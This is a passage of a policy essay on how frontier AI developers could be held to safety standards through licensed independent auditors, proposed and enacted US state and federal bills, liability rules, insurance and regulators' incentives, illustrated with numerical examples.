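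Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, supports the bill because it would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods and let the government revoke their licences when their work fails in practice. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, published in *Accounting Today*, Germer (2026) calls the act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

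The bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released a broader draft in June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an IVO to audit it twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have issued the licences, with up to $100 million a year in funding for three years.

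The draft's audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. That would have limited the value of a licence, so auditors would have had less reason to fear losing one. The draft also lacked the exception for auditors whose clients ignored their warnings. An IVO could have lost its licence because a model it had checked was unsafe, even if it had reported the flaw before the developer launched the model.

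Both versions would limit state law. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reports. It lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the Act targets. Large developers would then face a federal compliance audit instead of the Illinois one. The change might do little harm if the federal government enforced its requirement well, but if it didn't, states would have less power to compensate.

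The bill has not become law. It was introduced on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the 11 AI bills that did clear committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January 2027.

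### Virginia and California

Virginia's HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

California already has a law on IVOs, SB 813, although AI Frontiers described the bill as having failed in August 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the legislature's record, shows that the bill became law on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. The confusion may have arisen because the bill changed so much before it passed.

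The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version of the bill that would have given developers a liability shield, protecting them from civil liability for harm caused by certified models. A later version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission to write minimum standards covering compliance with California law and advanced standards to reward systems that did substantially better.

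The final law is more modest. The office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework run by the state's Government Operations Agency. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law provides for IVOs, which must have expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, and it sets up working groups to identify safety standards. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's proposal, it does not require developers to hire an IVO.

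A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The Transparency Coalition adds that nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. This should make it harder for unqualified firms to sell worthless audits. However, registered auditors can still be lenient, and developers can still choose not to buy an audit.

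California's working groups will also have to decide what an assessment should cover. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important ways that AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An effective scheme would need to base assessments on how harm happens rather than on whichever tests are easiest to run, and to prevent companies from using a certificate to deflect responsibility for harm.

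The Center's example of poor design is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for public audit reports from 391 employers and found only 18. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so the missing reports did not prove that the other employers had broken it. An AI developer with similar discretion could decide that its riskiest system didn't need an audit.

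### An auditor of auditors

Licensing tests whether an auditor can do good work, but not whether it continues to do so. Accounting faced this problem after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that inspects the firms auditing companies listed in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget.

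The board registers audit firms and sets standards for their work. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and interview the team to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. They publish the main failures they find. The board can also fine firms, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration.

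Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. This body would be a non-profit so that it could keep up with the private sector, but the government would have the final say on its standards, which would give the body legitimacy. It would need power to discipline auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. Until it exists, Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits are.

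An AI inspector could go further than an accounting inspector and repeat part of the audit. In the imaginary case, the inspector would check whether the auditor had tried splitting requests, then run that test on a preserved copy of the model. The inspector would also compare the auditor's notes with its final report to see whether the auditor had downgraded a serious finding to an "area for improvement".

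Fines would make it easier to punish ordinary carelessness. A government that would never close one of its two auditors might still fine it $3 million. If inspectors caught a lenient audit 20% of the time, the expected fine would be $600,000, more than the $400,000 that leniency was worth in the earlier example. The government could then reserve revocation for auditors that failed repeatedly.

#### Whether accounting inspections worked

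The best evidence comes from comparing auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) did this for foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries whose governments kept American inspectors out. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also seemed to manipulate earnings less. Countries differ in other ways, so inspections may not explain the whole gap.

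Investors also seem to have found companies' earnings figures more believable after inspections began. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares companies whose inspections began at different times, and finds that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once inspections had started.

Inspections have not made poor financial auditing rare. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. Still, inspections had been running for two decades by then, and financial auditing has much more detailed standards than AI auditing.

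Auditors can also game inspections. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former board employees who helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and its staff improved the paperwork in advance. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI inspectorate would be especially vulnerable to such leaks, because it would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the auditors and developers. There would be so few frontier audits that the inspectorate could inspect them all, which would make a leaked list much less useful.

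The PCAOB's position has become less secure. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision, and early in 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and several new members. An AI inspectorate could face the same political pressure, particularly if it angered a few very large companies. A fixed levy would protect its budget from yearly bargaining, but a legislature could still abolish it.

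### Too few auditors

Every arrangement described here requires enough competent auditors. Inspectors would have to come largely from the few hundred people who already specialise in frontier AI evaluation. The researcher Maurice Chiodo, who told Krywko about auditing around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, since it can't check the work of a role it lacks.

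METR's November study of Anthropic took 27.5 person-weeks and dealt mainly with one question. If a full assessment covered ten questions of that size, it would take about six person-years. Assessing six developers twice a year would then need about 72 full-time specialists. That might be possible with today's workforce, but many of those people already have other work, and some would have conflicts of interest.

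A competitive market needs more people than this, because auditors must be able to take on new clients. Suppose three IVOs each serve two developers and the government revokes one licence. Its two clients must move to the remaining IVOs, whose workload immediately rises by half. Without spare staff, those IVOs would have to rush their audits, or the government would have to leave the bad auditor in business.

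The FRONTIER Act partly allows for the shortage. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the government first licensing one with room for a client, so they would not have to hire an auditor before one was available. But if no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. If only one did, developers would have no choice of auditor, and the government would find it very hard to revoke that auditor's licence.

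Lower standards would bring in more auditors but risk the low-grade reports that Brundage fears, while stricter standards can shrink the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that over 600 small audit firms left the American market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits from their new auditors. But accounting had many other firms to take over the work, whereas AI auditing could lose a whole speciality if two or three organisations closed.

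Brundage and colleagues suggest ways for the auditing industry to grow without treating every auditor as equally qualified. Accreditation could have several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities. A new firm might first qualify to test cybersecurity safeguards and only later to lead an audit of a whole company. Auditors could also form consortia or subcontract work they cannot do themselves. The FRONTIER Act permits subcontracting but keeps the main IVO responsible for the result, which gives that IVO a reason to check the subcontractor's work.

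While auditors are scarce, a government may also do better to audit fewer developers thoroughly. Suppose there are six developers to check and enough experts for three full teams, each with a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw. Splitting the experts into six small teams might reduce each team's chance to 20%. If a lottery chose three developers for full audits, each developer would have a 50% chance of selection and so a 30% chance of detection. The fine needed to deter a $100 million gain would fall from $500 million to about $333 million, provided that developers didn't learn the result of the draw before deciding how careful to be. Customers would need to know that the other three developers had no certificate that year.

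## Liability and insurance

*Tort law* lets people sue those who harm them, so victims can act for themselves, whereas licences and inspections work only if officials are willing to act. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its model does has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator is watching.

In the imaginary case, the flaw had a 1% chance of leading to a $50 billion attack, and the developer launched because it expected to bear only a tenth of the damage. If liability made it expect to bear more than a fifth, the $100 million delay would be cheaper than launching.

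Liability also adjusts to the size of the danger, unlike a fixed fine. The Institute for Law and AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make this point, and add that liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who often know best which ones are cheap. Developers and their customers can agree by contract who will pay for many failures, but a third party, such as a hospital hit by a cyberattack, has no contract with the developer and depends on the courts.

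### Proving the case

Lawsuits are most practical when the victim knows which product caused the damage and can estimate the loss in dollars. Tech Policy Press reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, sued Google for $110 million, claiming that incorrect search results had cost it $24 million in sales in 2024.

The hospital would find it much harder to win. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, American law generally makes AI developers liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm. The hospital would first have to discover that the attackers used this model. It would then have to show that a standard safeguard would have stopped them, even though they might have got the same help from another model. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's logs, and the developer could blame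 the attackers.

Victims must overcome all of these obstacles to win compensation, so the probabilities multiply. If they have a 50% chance of tracing the attack to the model and then a 40% chance of proving the rest, the developer expects to pay for 20% of the damage. Repairing the flaw would then cost the developer as much as launching with it. Under *strict liability*, victims would not have to show that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

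### Firms that cannot pay

A company is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay what a court might order. Let *c* be the chance that a court holds the developer liable after a disaster, and *A* its assets. With *p*, *H* and *D* again standing for the probability of harm, its size and the cost of delay, liability makes the repair worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × (the smaller of *A* and *H*) > *D*.

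For the $50 billion attack, the developer's expected payments are:

| Developer's assets | If courts always hold it liable | If they do so half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $25 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| $50 billion or more | $500 million | $250 million |

A developer with $5 billion launches with the flaw even if the courts work perfectly, because it cannot lose more than it has. It also has no financial reason to care how far the damage from a disaster exceeds $5 billion. A $50 billion attack would bankrupt it just as a $500 billion one would, so it would not pay anything to reduce the damage from $500 billion to $50 billion.

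Much of the leading developers' value, which on paper far exceeds $5 billion, rests on hoped-for future profits, and a catastrophe could destroy it long before the victims got to court. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company also disclosed that it had promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, and that its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

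The worst catastrophes might leave no working courts, or nobody to sue. Trout (2024) notes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, so a government guarantee wouldn't help. Liability could influence a developer only if the developer had to pay before such a disaster. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a flaw creates $500 million in expected harm from a catastrophe, and also has a 10% chance of causing a minor attack that victims can trace and prove. Damages of $5 billion for the minor attack, which the developer could just about pay, would cost it $500 million in expectation, equal to the full expected harm from the catastrophe. However, a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen.

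Another approach makes the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how this would give developers a reason to watch one another, share safety methods and perhaps insure themselves jointly, as many large American law firms do. If the developer with $5 billion caused the $50 billion attack, five rivals would owe $9 billion each. With a 1% chance of the attack, each rival's expected loss from the flaw is $90 million. The repair costs $100 million, and together the rivals should be willing to pay up to $450 million for it. But they would have to know about the flaw, and a developer has little wish to show its bug reports to competitors.

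### Liability shields

Liability can make developers less willing to accept audits. If an auditor writes down that managers knew about a flaw, someone suing the developer has evidence they would otherwise lack. A *liability shield* reverses this incentive by giving certified developers full or partial protection from lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813 included one.

Suppose a developer expects to lose $50 million in lawsuits over the flaw and $200 million over other faults. A certificate that costs $1 million would protect it from all of them. Its expected costs are then:

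| | Repairs | Certificate | Lawsuits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, no repair | $0 | $0 | $250 million | $250 million |
| Strict certifier that demands the repair | $100 million | $1 million | $0 | $101 million |
| Lax certifier that demands nothing | $0 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |

If all certifiers are strict, the shield leads the developer to make a repair that liability alone would not have led it to make, and the developer saves $149 million. But a single lax certifier is enough to prevent the repair, because it can save the developer another $100 million.

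The public is then worse off than with no shield. The flaw still carries an expected harm of $500 million, but the victims can no longer recover anything. The developer also loses its reason to make cheaper repairs, because the lax certificate protects it from the $50 million in lawsuits that it would have spent $30 million to avoid. Since a certificate confers immunity, whoever approves the certifiers in effect decides which developers get it.

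Lawmakers can limit the damage by narrowing the liability shield. For example, they could protect certified developers only from claims over users' misuse, or withdraw the protection from any developer that misled its certifier.

A liability shield is also worth less to a developer that doesn't expect to pay for the disasters it causes. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* therefore proposes that verification be voluntary for harm to people and property, with legal clarity and access to insurance as rewards, but compulsory for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

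#### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has chosen something much weaker than immunity. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five IVOs to assess AI models in a pilot that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031.

Each applicant must list the harms it intends to prevent, propose an acceptable level of risk for each, and explain how it will measure whether AI models meet that level. An approved IVO must reassess a model after any material change to its training data, intended use or deployment.

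When a private party sues over injury or property damage, a developer can use its certificate from an independent verification organization (IVO) as evidence that it took care, if the case concerns a risk the state approved that IVO to check. The victim can still argue that the IVO missed something. The developer cannot use the certificate if it behaved recklessly, materially misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. It also cannot use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency.

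In the example above, suppose that a certificate from a lax IVO reduced the expected cost of lawsuits by 20%, from $250 million to $200 million. The developer would still gain from buying the certificate, but it would also gain from any repair that cost less than the remaining $40 million of lawsuits over the flaw. However, such partial protection gives the developer less reason to hire a strict IVO. If a strict IVO demanded the $100 million repair, the developer would save only $90 million in lawsuits ($50 million from removing the flaw and 20% of the other $200 million), so it would not hire that IVO.

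Applicants propose their own definitions of acceptable risk, so much depends on the department's first decision about each IVO. The commissioner can later remove an IVO if its methods prove ineffective or misleading, or if a model it certified causes harm that reveals a serious deficiency in those methods. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after the pilot starts. That is probably long enough to learn whether developers want certificates, but not whether certified models cause less harm.

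### Insurance instead of certification

An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes replacing developer-chosen certifiers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer has a direct financial reason to assess risk accurately because it may have to pay for the damage from its own capital if it misses a flaw, whereas a certifier that misses one keeps its fee.

Suppose the law requires the developer with $5 billion in assets to buy $20 billion of insurance. The insurer first sends engineers to examine the model, and they find the flaw. Because the flaw has a 1% chance of costing the insurer $20 billion, the insurer adds $200 million to the premium until the developer repairs it. The developer makes the repair, since the delay costs only $100 million. In this example, the developer's assets and insurance together only have to exceed $10 billion, rather than cover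 the full $50 billion of possible damage, because 1% of $10 billion equals the cost of the delay.

This result depends on the insurer being able to detect the flaw. If one developer in five has a flaw like this and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge each of them an extra $40 million. Repairing the flaw then doesn't lower the developer's premium, so the developer launches without repairing it. For smaller disasters, insurance can even weaken the incentive to prevent them. An uninsured developer would lose $4 billion in a $4 billion attack, but an insured one might lose nothing, which is the moral hazard described at the start.

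The insurer has good reason to inspect developers. If one developer in five has a flaw, an inspection has a 60% chance of finding it, and finding it saves the insurer $200 million, then each inspection saves an average of 0.2 × 0.6 × $200 million = $24 million, far more than the cost of a $1 million audit. The insurer can also make the developer bear the first part of any loss, or refuse cover until the developer improves its safeguards. It could refuse to pay when a developer had been grossly negligent, but that would leave the victims with nothing. A compulsory policy should therefore pay the victims first and let the insurer recover the money from the developer afterwards.

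Developers would still choose their insurers, and some insurers might offer cheap cover and ask few questions. If the attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, a careless insurer would have a 90% chance of collecting premiums for ten years without a claim. Its managers might have collected their bonuses and left by the time it had to pay. An insurer with $1 billion in capital that has promised to cover $20 billion in losses is also judgment-proof, like the developer. The government would therefore need to check that insurers had enough money to pay claims, which insurance regulators already know how to do.

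#### Other ways to provide the money

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) recommends requiring a few major AI developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and argues against a broader mandate. The developers would preferably buy this coverage from a *mutual*, a single specialist insurer that they own together. Competing insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers, and a single insurer avoids this. It also has more reason to fund safety research, because it benefits when the research helps any of its clients. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a *captive*, an insurer that it alone owns, because no outsider's money would then be at stake.

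In a mutual, developers would judge their competitors' safeguards and could use high premiums to hold back a smaller rival. If the mutual made a mistake, developers would have no other insurer to turn to.

*Catastrophe bonds* raise money from investors instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a scheme in which investors put money into a separate legal entity, which usually holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them regular interest, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose money held as collateral. Because that money is already set aside, there is no danger that a bankrupt insurer will fail to pay. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover for a licence. But investors who each hold a small share of a bond have little reason to inspect the developer themselves, so they would probably rely on somebody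 else's audit.

The government could also provide the insurance itself. Trout's earlier paper proposes a compulsory programme in which developers above a computing threshold would pay the government premiums based on their risk. The government would influence developers directly instead of through insurers, but it would have to avoid undercharging companies it might be eager to help.

### Whether insurers have made other industries safer

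Insurers have sometimes been good inspectors. Hartford Steam Boiler was founded in 1866, a year after exploding boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. It sold insurance together with regular inspections by its own engineers. Boiler explosions eventually became rare, but better materials and state safety codes also helped, and it is hard to say how much the insurer contributed.

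The Institute for Law and AI uses fire insurance to explain why an insurer may care more about safety than its customers do. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner gains nothing from that. A company that insures most of the street does gain, so it has more reason to pay for fire safety. An insurer covering several AI developers might pay for shared safety research for the same reason. This argument comes from an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance company where Trout also works.

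Car insurance gives less reason for optimism. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many of them made car insurance compulsory, and found that wider coverage led to more traffic deaths. Drivers apparently took less care once an insurer would pay for the damage. But an insurer could inspect six AI developers far more thoroughly than it can monitor millions of drivers.

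The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are the best-known sceptics of relying on insurers. In Trout's summary of the case against it, insurers have often failed to control moral hazard or coordinate with one another, and have underpriced risks to gain market share. Some have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid being sued. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since applied the argument to AI, using cybersecurity as the precedent.

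Cybersecurity is probably the closest comparison, because the threat changes quickly and outsiders struggle to judge a company's defences. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and says it did so without developing ways to verify customers' security. Insurers learned to price the risk but could do little to reduce it. If AI insurers relied on questionnaires, as cyber insurers did, the developer in the imaginary case could report that its model refused dangerous requests without mentioning the split ones.

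Trout does not deny these failures but argues that insurance helps most where other incentives are weakest. Buyers can punish the seller of a faulty product by going elsewhere, but the market provides much less discipline when an accident hurts strangers and could bankrupt the company responsible, so an insurer has more to add in those cases. This is a reasonable account of where insurers could be useful, but it doesn't show that they could measure the risk.

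#### Nuclear power

Nuclear power shows how an industry can insure against a catastrophe that no single company could pay for. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators now buy the first $500 million of cover for each site from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs. Together, the insurance and contributions come to roughly $16 billion, and the act generally limits the industry's liability to that amount. Six AI developers would each have to promise almost $2.7 billion to provide as much.

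The second layer of liability cover gives each operator a stake in its competitors' safety, and the industry monitors itself closely. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants, and the mutual that insures their property considers the results when it sets premiums. But operators created the institute only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when both layers were already in place. A federal regulator with the power to close plants also backed the inspections. The nuclear record therefore supports combining insurance with regulation, but offers little support for replacing regulation with insurance.

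The limit on liability also means that operators don't have to insure against damage above $16 billion, so they have less reason to prevent it. Critics have long called the limit a hidden subsidy. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for AI along the lines of Price-Anderson, together with licensed IVOs. The backstop would face the same objection if developers paid nothing for it.

### The insurance market in 2026

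Without a mandate, many insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies covering professional mistakes, and most customers had not checked whether they were still covered.

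Many other policies don't mention AI at all. In *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, Rosanes (2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where the omission could lead to disputes over claims. A hospital's insurer might call the attack an AI loss while its AI insurer called it a cyber loss, and each could refuse to pay. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) also expects disputes over the new exclusions.

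CSIS blames insurers' retreat from AI coverage mainly on missing information. Insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. Excluding AI from a policy is the simplest response, but it also removes the insurer's reason to collect this information.

Some insurers have started to sell specialist cover. In March 2026, Munich Re's HSB (formerly Hartford Steam Boiler) launched an AI liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses. AI Central's *The coverage gap* lists the kinds of accident the policy is meant to cover, such as a flood caused by a chatbot's instructions for installing an appliance. Insurers know how to price frequent, limited losses like these, which have little in common with a $50 billion cyberattack.

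Certification is developing alongside the cover. AIUC now offers its certificate for AI agents, AIUC-1, jointly with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Desai explains that the joint offering combines quarterly technical tests of the agents with a SOC 2 examination, the standard accountants' review of how a technology company protects its customers' data. If a company changes its product at a random time, the next quarterly test will come an average of six weeks later, compared with six months for a yearly test. But certifying an agent is much narrower than auditing a frontier developer, and the companies offering the certificate profit from selling it.

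Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to buy from frontier developers only if their insurance explicitly covers those risks. The purchasing rule would create some demand for such coverage without a general mandate. But developers would have trouble meeting the requirement if no insurer would sell them enough coverage.

### The auditor's own liability

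Auditors also respond to the prospect of being sued. Suppose a careful audit finds 60% of serious flaws, while a hasty one finds 20% and costs $500,000 less. Suppose also that one model in five has a serious flaw, and that an undetected flaw has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The hasty audit then raises the chance of a disaster by 0.2 × 0.4 × 1%, or 0.08 percentage points. Liability for a disaster would have to exceed $625 million for the auditor to expect to lose more than it saved. Few AI auditors could pay close to that, so they are judgment-proof too. If a contract capped damages at $10 million, the hasty audit would add only $8,000 to the auditor's expected liability.

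Heavy liability, by contrast, would lead auditors to refuse the most dangerous models, or to charge so much that only the richest developers could hire them. In this example, careful auditors still miss 40% of flaws. If courts made them pay $625 million for every disaster caused by a flaw they missed, they would expect to pay an average of $500,000 in damages per audit. For a model whose flaws were ten times more likely to cause a disaster, they would expect to pay $5 million, several times their fee. Accountants have often dropped clients that seemed likely to get them sued.

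A negligence standard avoids this in theory, because only careless auditors would pay. In practice, a flaw looks obvious once it has caused a disaster, so a jury might conclude that any competent auditor would have found it. Written standards would help an honest auditor prove that it did the work, and they would suit the conditional safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues recommend. The FRONTIER Act's protection for licensed IVOs is much broader, since it would cover careless ones too.

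Lawmakers also have to decide who may sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for negligence, because auditors could then owe unlimited sums to anyone who read their reports. A frontier model could harm even more people, most of whom would never have heard of its auditor.

If an insurer hired the auditor, one well-informed client could hold the auditor to account. Their contract could set damages the auditor could pay, perhaps $5 million for skipping an agreed test, and the insurer could enforce it by checking the auditor's records without waiting for a disaster. If the chance of a check were 20%, the expected penalty would be $1 million, twice what the auditor saved by hurrying. The government would still have to make sure that somebody enforced tests for harms the policy excluded.

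## What keeps governments committed to safety

Most of the arrangements described so far depend on government officials, who have to collect fines, withdraw licences and make sure that insurers can pay. Even clawback pay works only if officials keep looking for problems that auditors missed. In a year without accidents, officials gain little from this work, and other aims compete for their attention.

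Governments usually face an election before lax AI oversight leads to a disaster. If lax oversight leaves a 2% chance of an AI disaster each year and careful oversight halves it, a lax government has a 96% chance of reaching an election two years away without a disaster, compared with 98% for a careful one. Voters can therefore learn almost nothing about the quality of oversight from whether a disaster has happened. They are much more likely to notice slower growth, and investment by AI companies adds to growth immediately.

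Governments also want powerful models for their own use. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that officials credit Maven, a military system that includes Anthropic's Claude, with shortening the targeting process in Iran from days to minutes. In February 2026 the Pentagon nevertheless declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. A government that depends on a model has reason to keep it available and to press its developer to relax restrictions.

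### Why regulators stop enforcing

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models enforcement as a choice that costs the regulator something. Users decide whether to trust and use an AI system, developers whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. Regulators, which may be public bodies or private firms acting on their behalf, receive funding only when people use AI.

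In the standard calculations, a user gains 4 from safe AI, a developer earns 4 from selling it, and a regulator receives 4 in funding. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. Punishing an unsafe developer costs the regulator another 0.5 and the developer 1.5. The harm from unsafe AI varies. If a user loses 2 from it, the payoffs when users trust AI are:

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
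|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −2 | 4 | 4 |

If users stay away, they get nothing, and the others lose whatever they spent on safety or enforcement.

Developers prefer to be safe if the regulator enforces (3.5 against 2.5) and unsafe if it doesn't (4 against 3.5). But the regulator earns more by not enforcing, whatever developers do. Let *x* be the share of users who trust AI, *y* the share of developers who are safe, *e* the cost of enforcing and *h* the cost of punishing an unsafe developer. Compared with doing nothing, enforcing earns a regulator

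−*e* − *x* × (1 − *y*) × *h*,

which is always negative. The developer's fine does not appear in this formula, so raising it cannot rescue enforcement. Regulators copy whichever of their peers earn more, enforcement dies out, and developers stop paying for safety. If unsafe AI harms users, they end up avoiding AI altogether. If it is merely less useful than safe AI, they use it anyway and it stays unsafe.

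#### Rewards and discerning users

A government could pay regulators a reward *w* for each unsafe developer they catch. Enforcing then earns

−*e* + *x* × (1 − *y*) × (*w* − *h*).

With a reward of 2 and every user trusting, enforcement pays only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. This reward is a bounty, so enforcement lapses once most developers are safe, as it did with bounties for auditors. Alalawi and colleagues found that the cycle of enforcement and neglect can repeat indefinitely. When unsafe AI did real harm, their simulations ended with no trust at all, because users left and regulators had nobody to catch. (They also list a stable outcome in which developers stay safe although nobody enforces. That appears to be a slip, since by their own formulas a developer there could save 0.5 by cutting corners and face no punishment.)

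Users who can tell good regulators from bad ones work better. Suppose users know each regulator's record and use AI only under regulators that enforce. A lax regulator then loses its funding, *f*, and even without a reward, enforcement pays when

*x* × *f* > *e* + *x* × (1 − *y*) × *h*.

With the standard figures, enforcement is worthwhile even if every developer is unsafe, as long as one user in seven would trust a good regulator and the rest avoid AI. But developers benefit from being safe only if more than a third of their encounters involve both such a user and a regulator that enforces.

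This remedy fails if enforcement is too expensive. When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 5, it exceeded the regulator's funding of 4, and enforcement was not worthwhile for the regulator even if all users were discerning. In some cases fewer people used AI than before, because they waited for approval that regulators could not afford to give.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) supports the case for wary users with a related model, in which trust means checking a partner less often. In that model, AI companies can shift more and more risk onto users who trust them fully.

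Neither model covers people who are harmed by AI without using it. A hospital attacked with the help of the flawed AI model from the imaginary case cannot protect itself by refusing to use that AI model. Real agencies also mostly get their money from legislatures, whether or not people use AI, so discerning users would have to influence that funding as voters. And rewarding good regulators works only if the government wants to pay the reward.

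### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. President Trump's staff then drafted an order under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 90 days before release.

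Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, with technology executives beside him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he spoke the night before and that morning with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised him on AI. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order, so the industry was not united.

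Trump signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. It cut the review from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. This was a modest retreat, because the review was voluntary in both versions. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies only one other notable change, a role for the Commerce secretary.

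The shorter period could still matter for flaws that are hard to find. If testers have a 2% chance of finding a flaw each day, they have an 84% chance of finding it in 90 days but only a 45% chance in 30.

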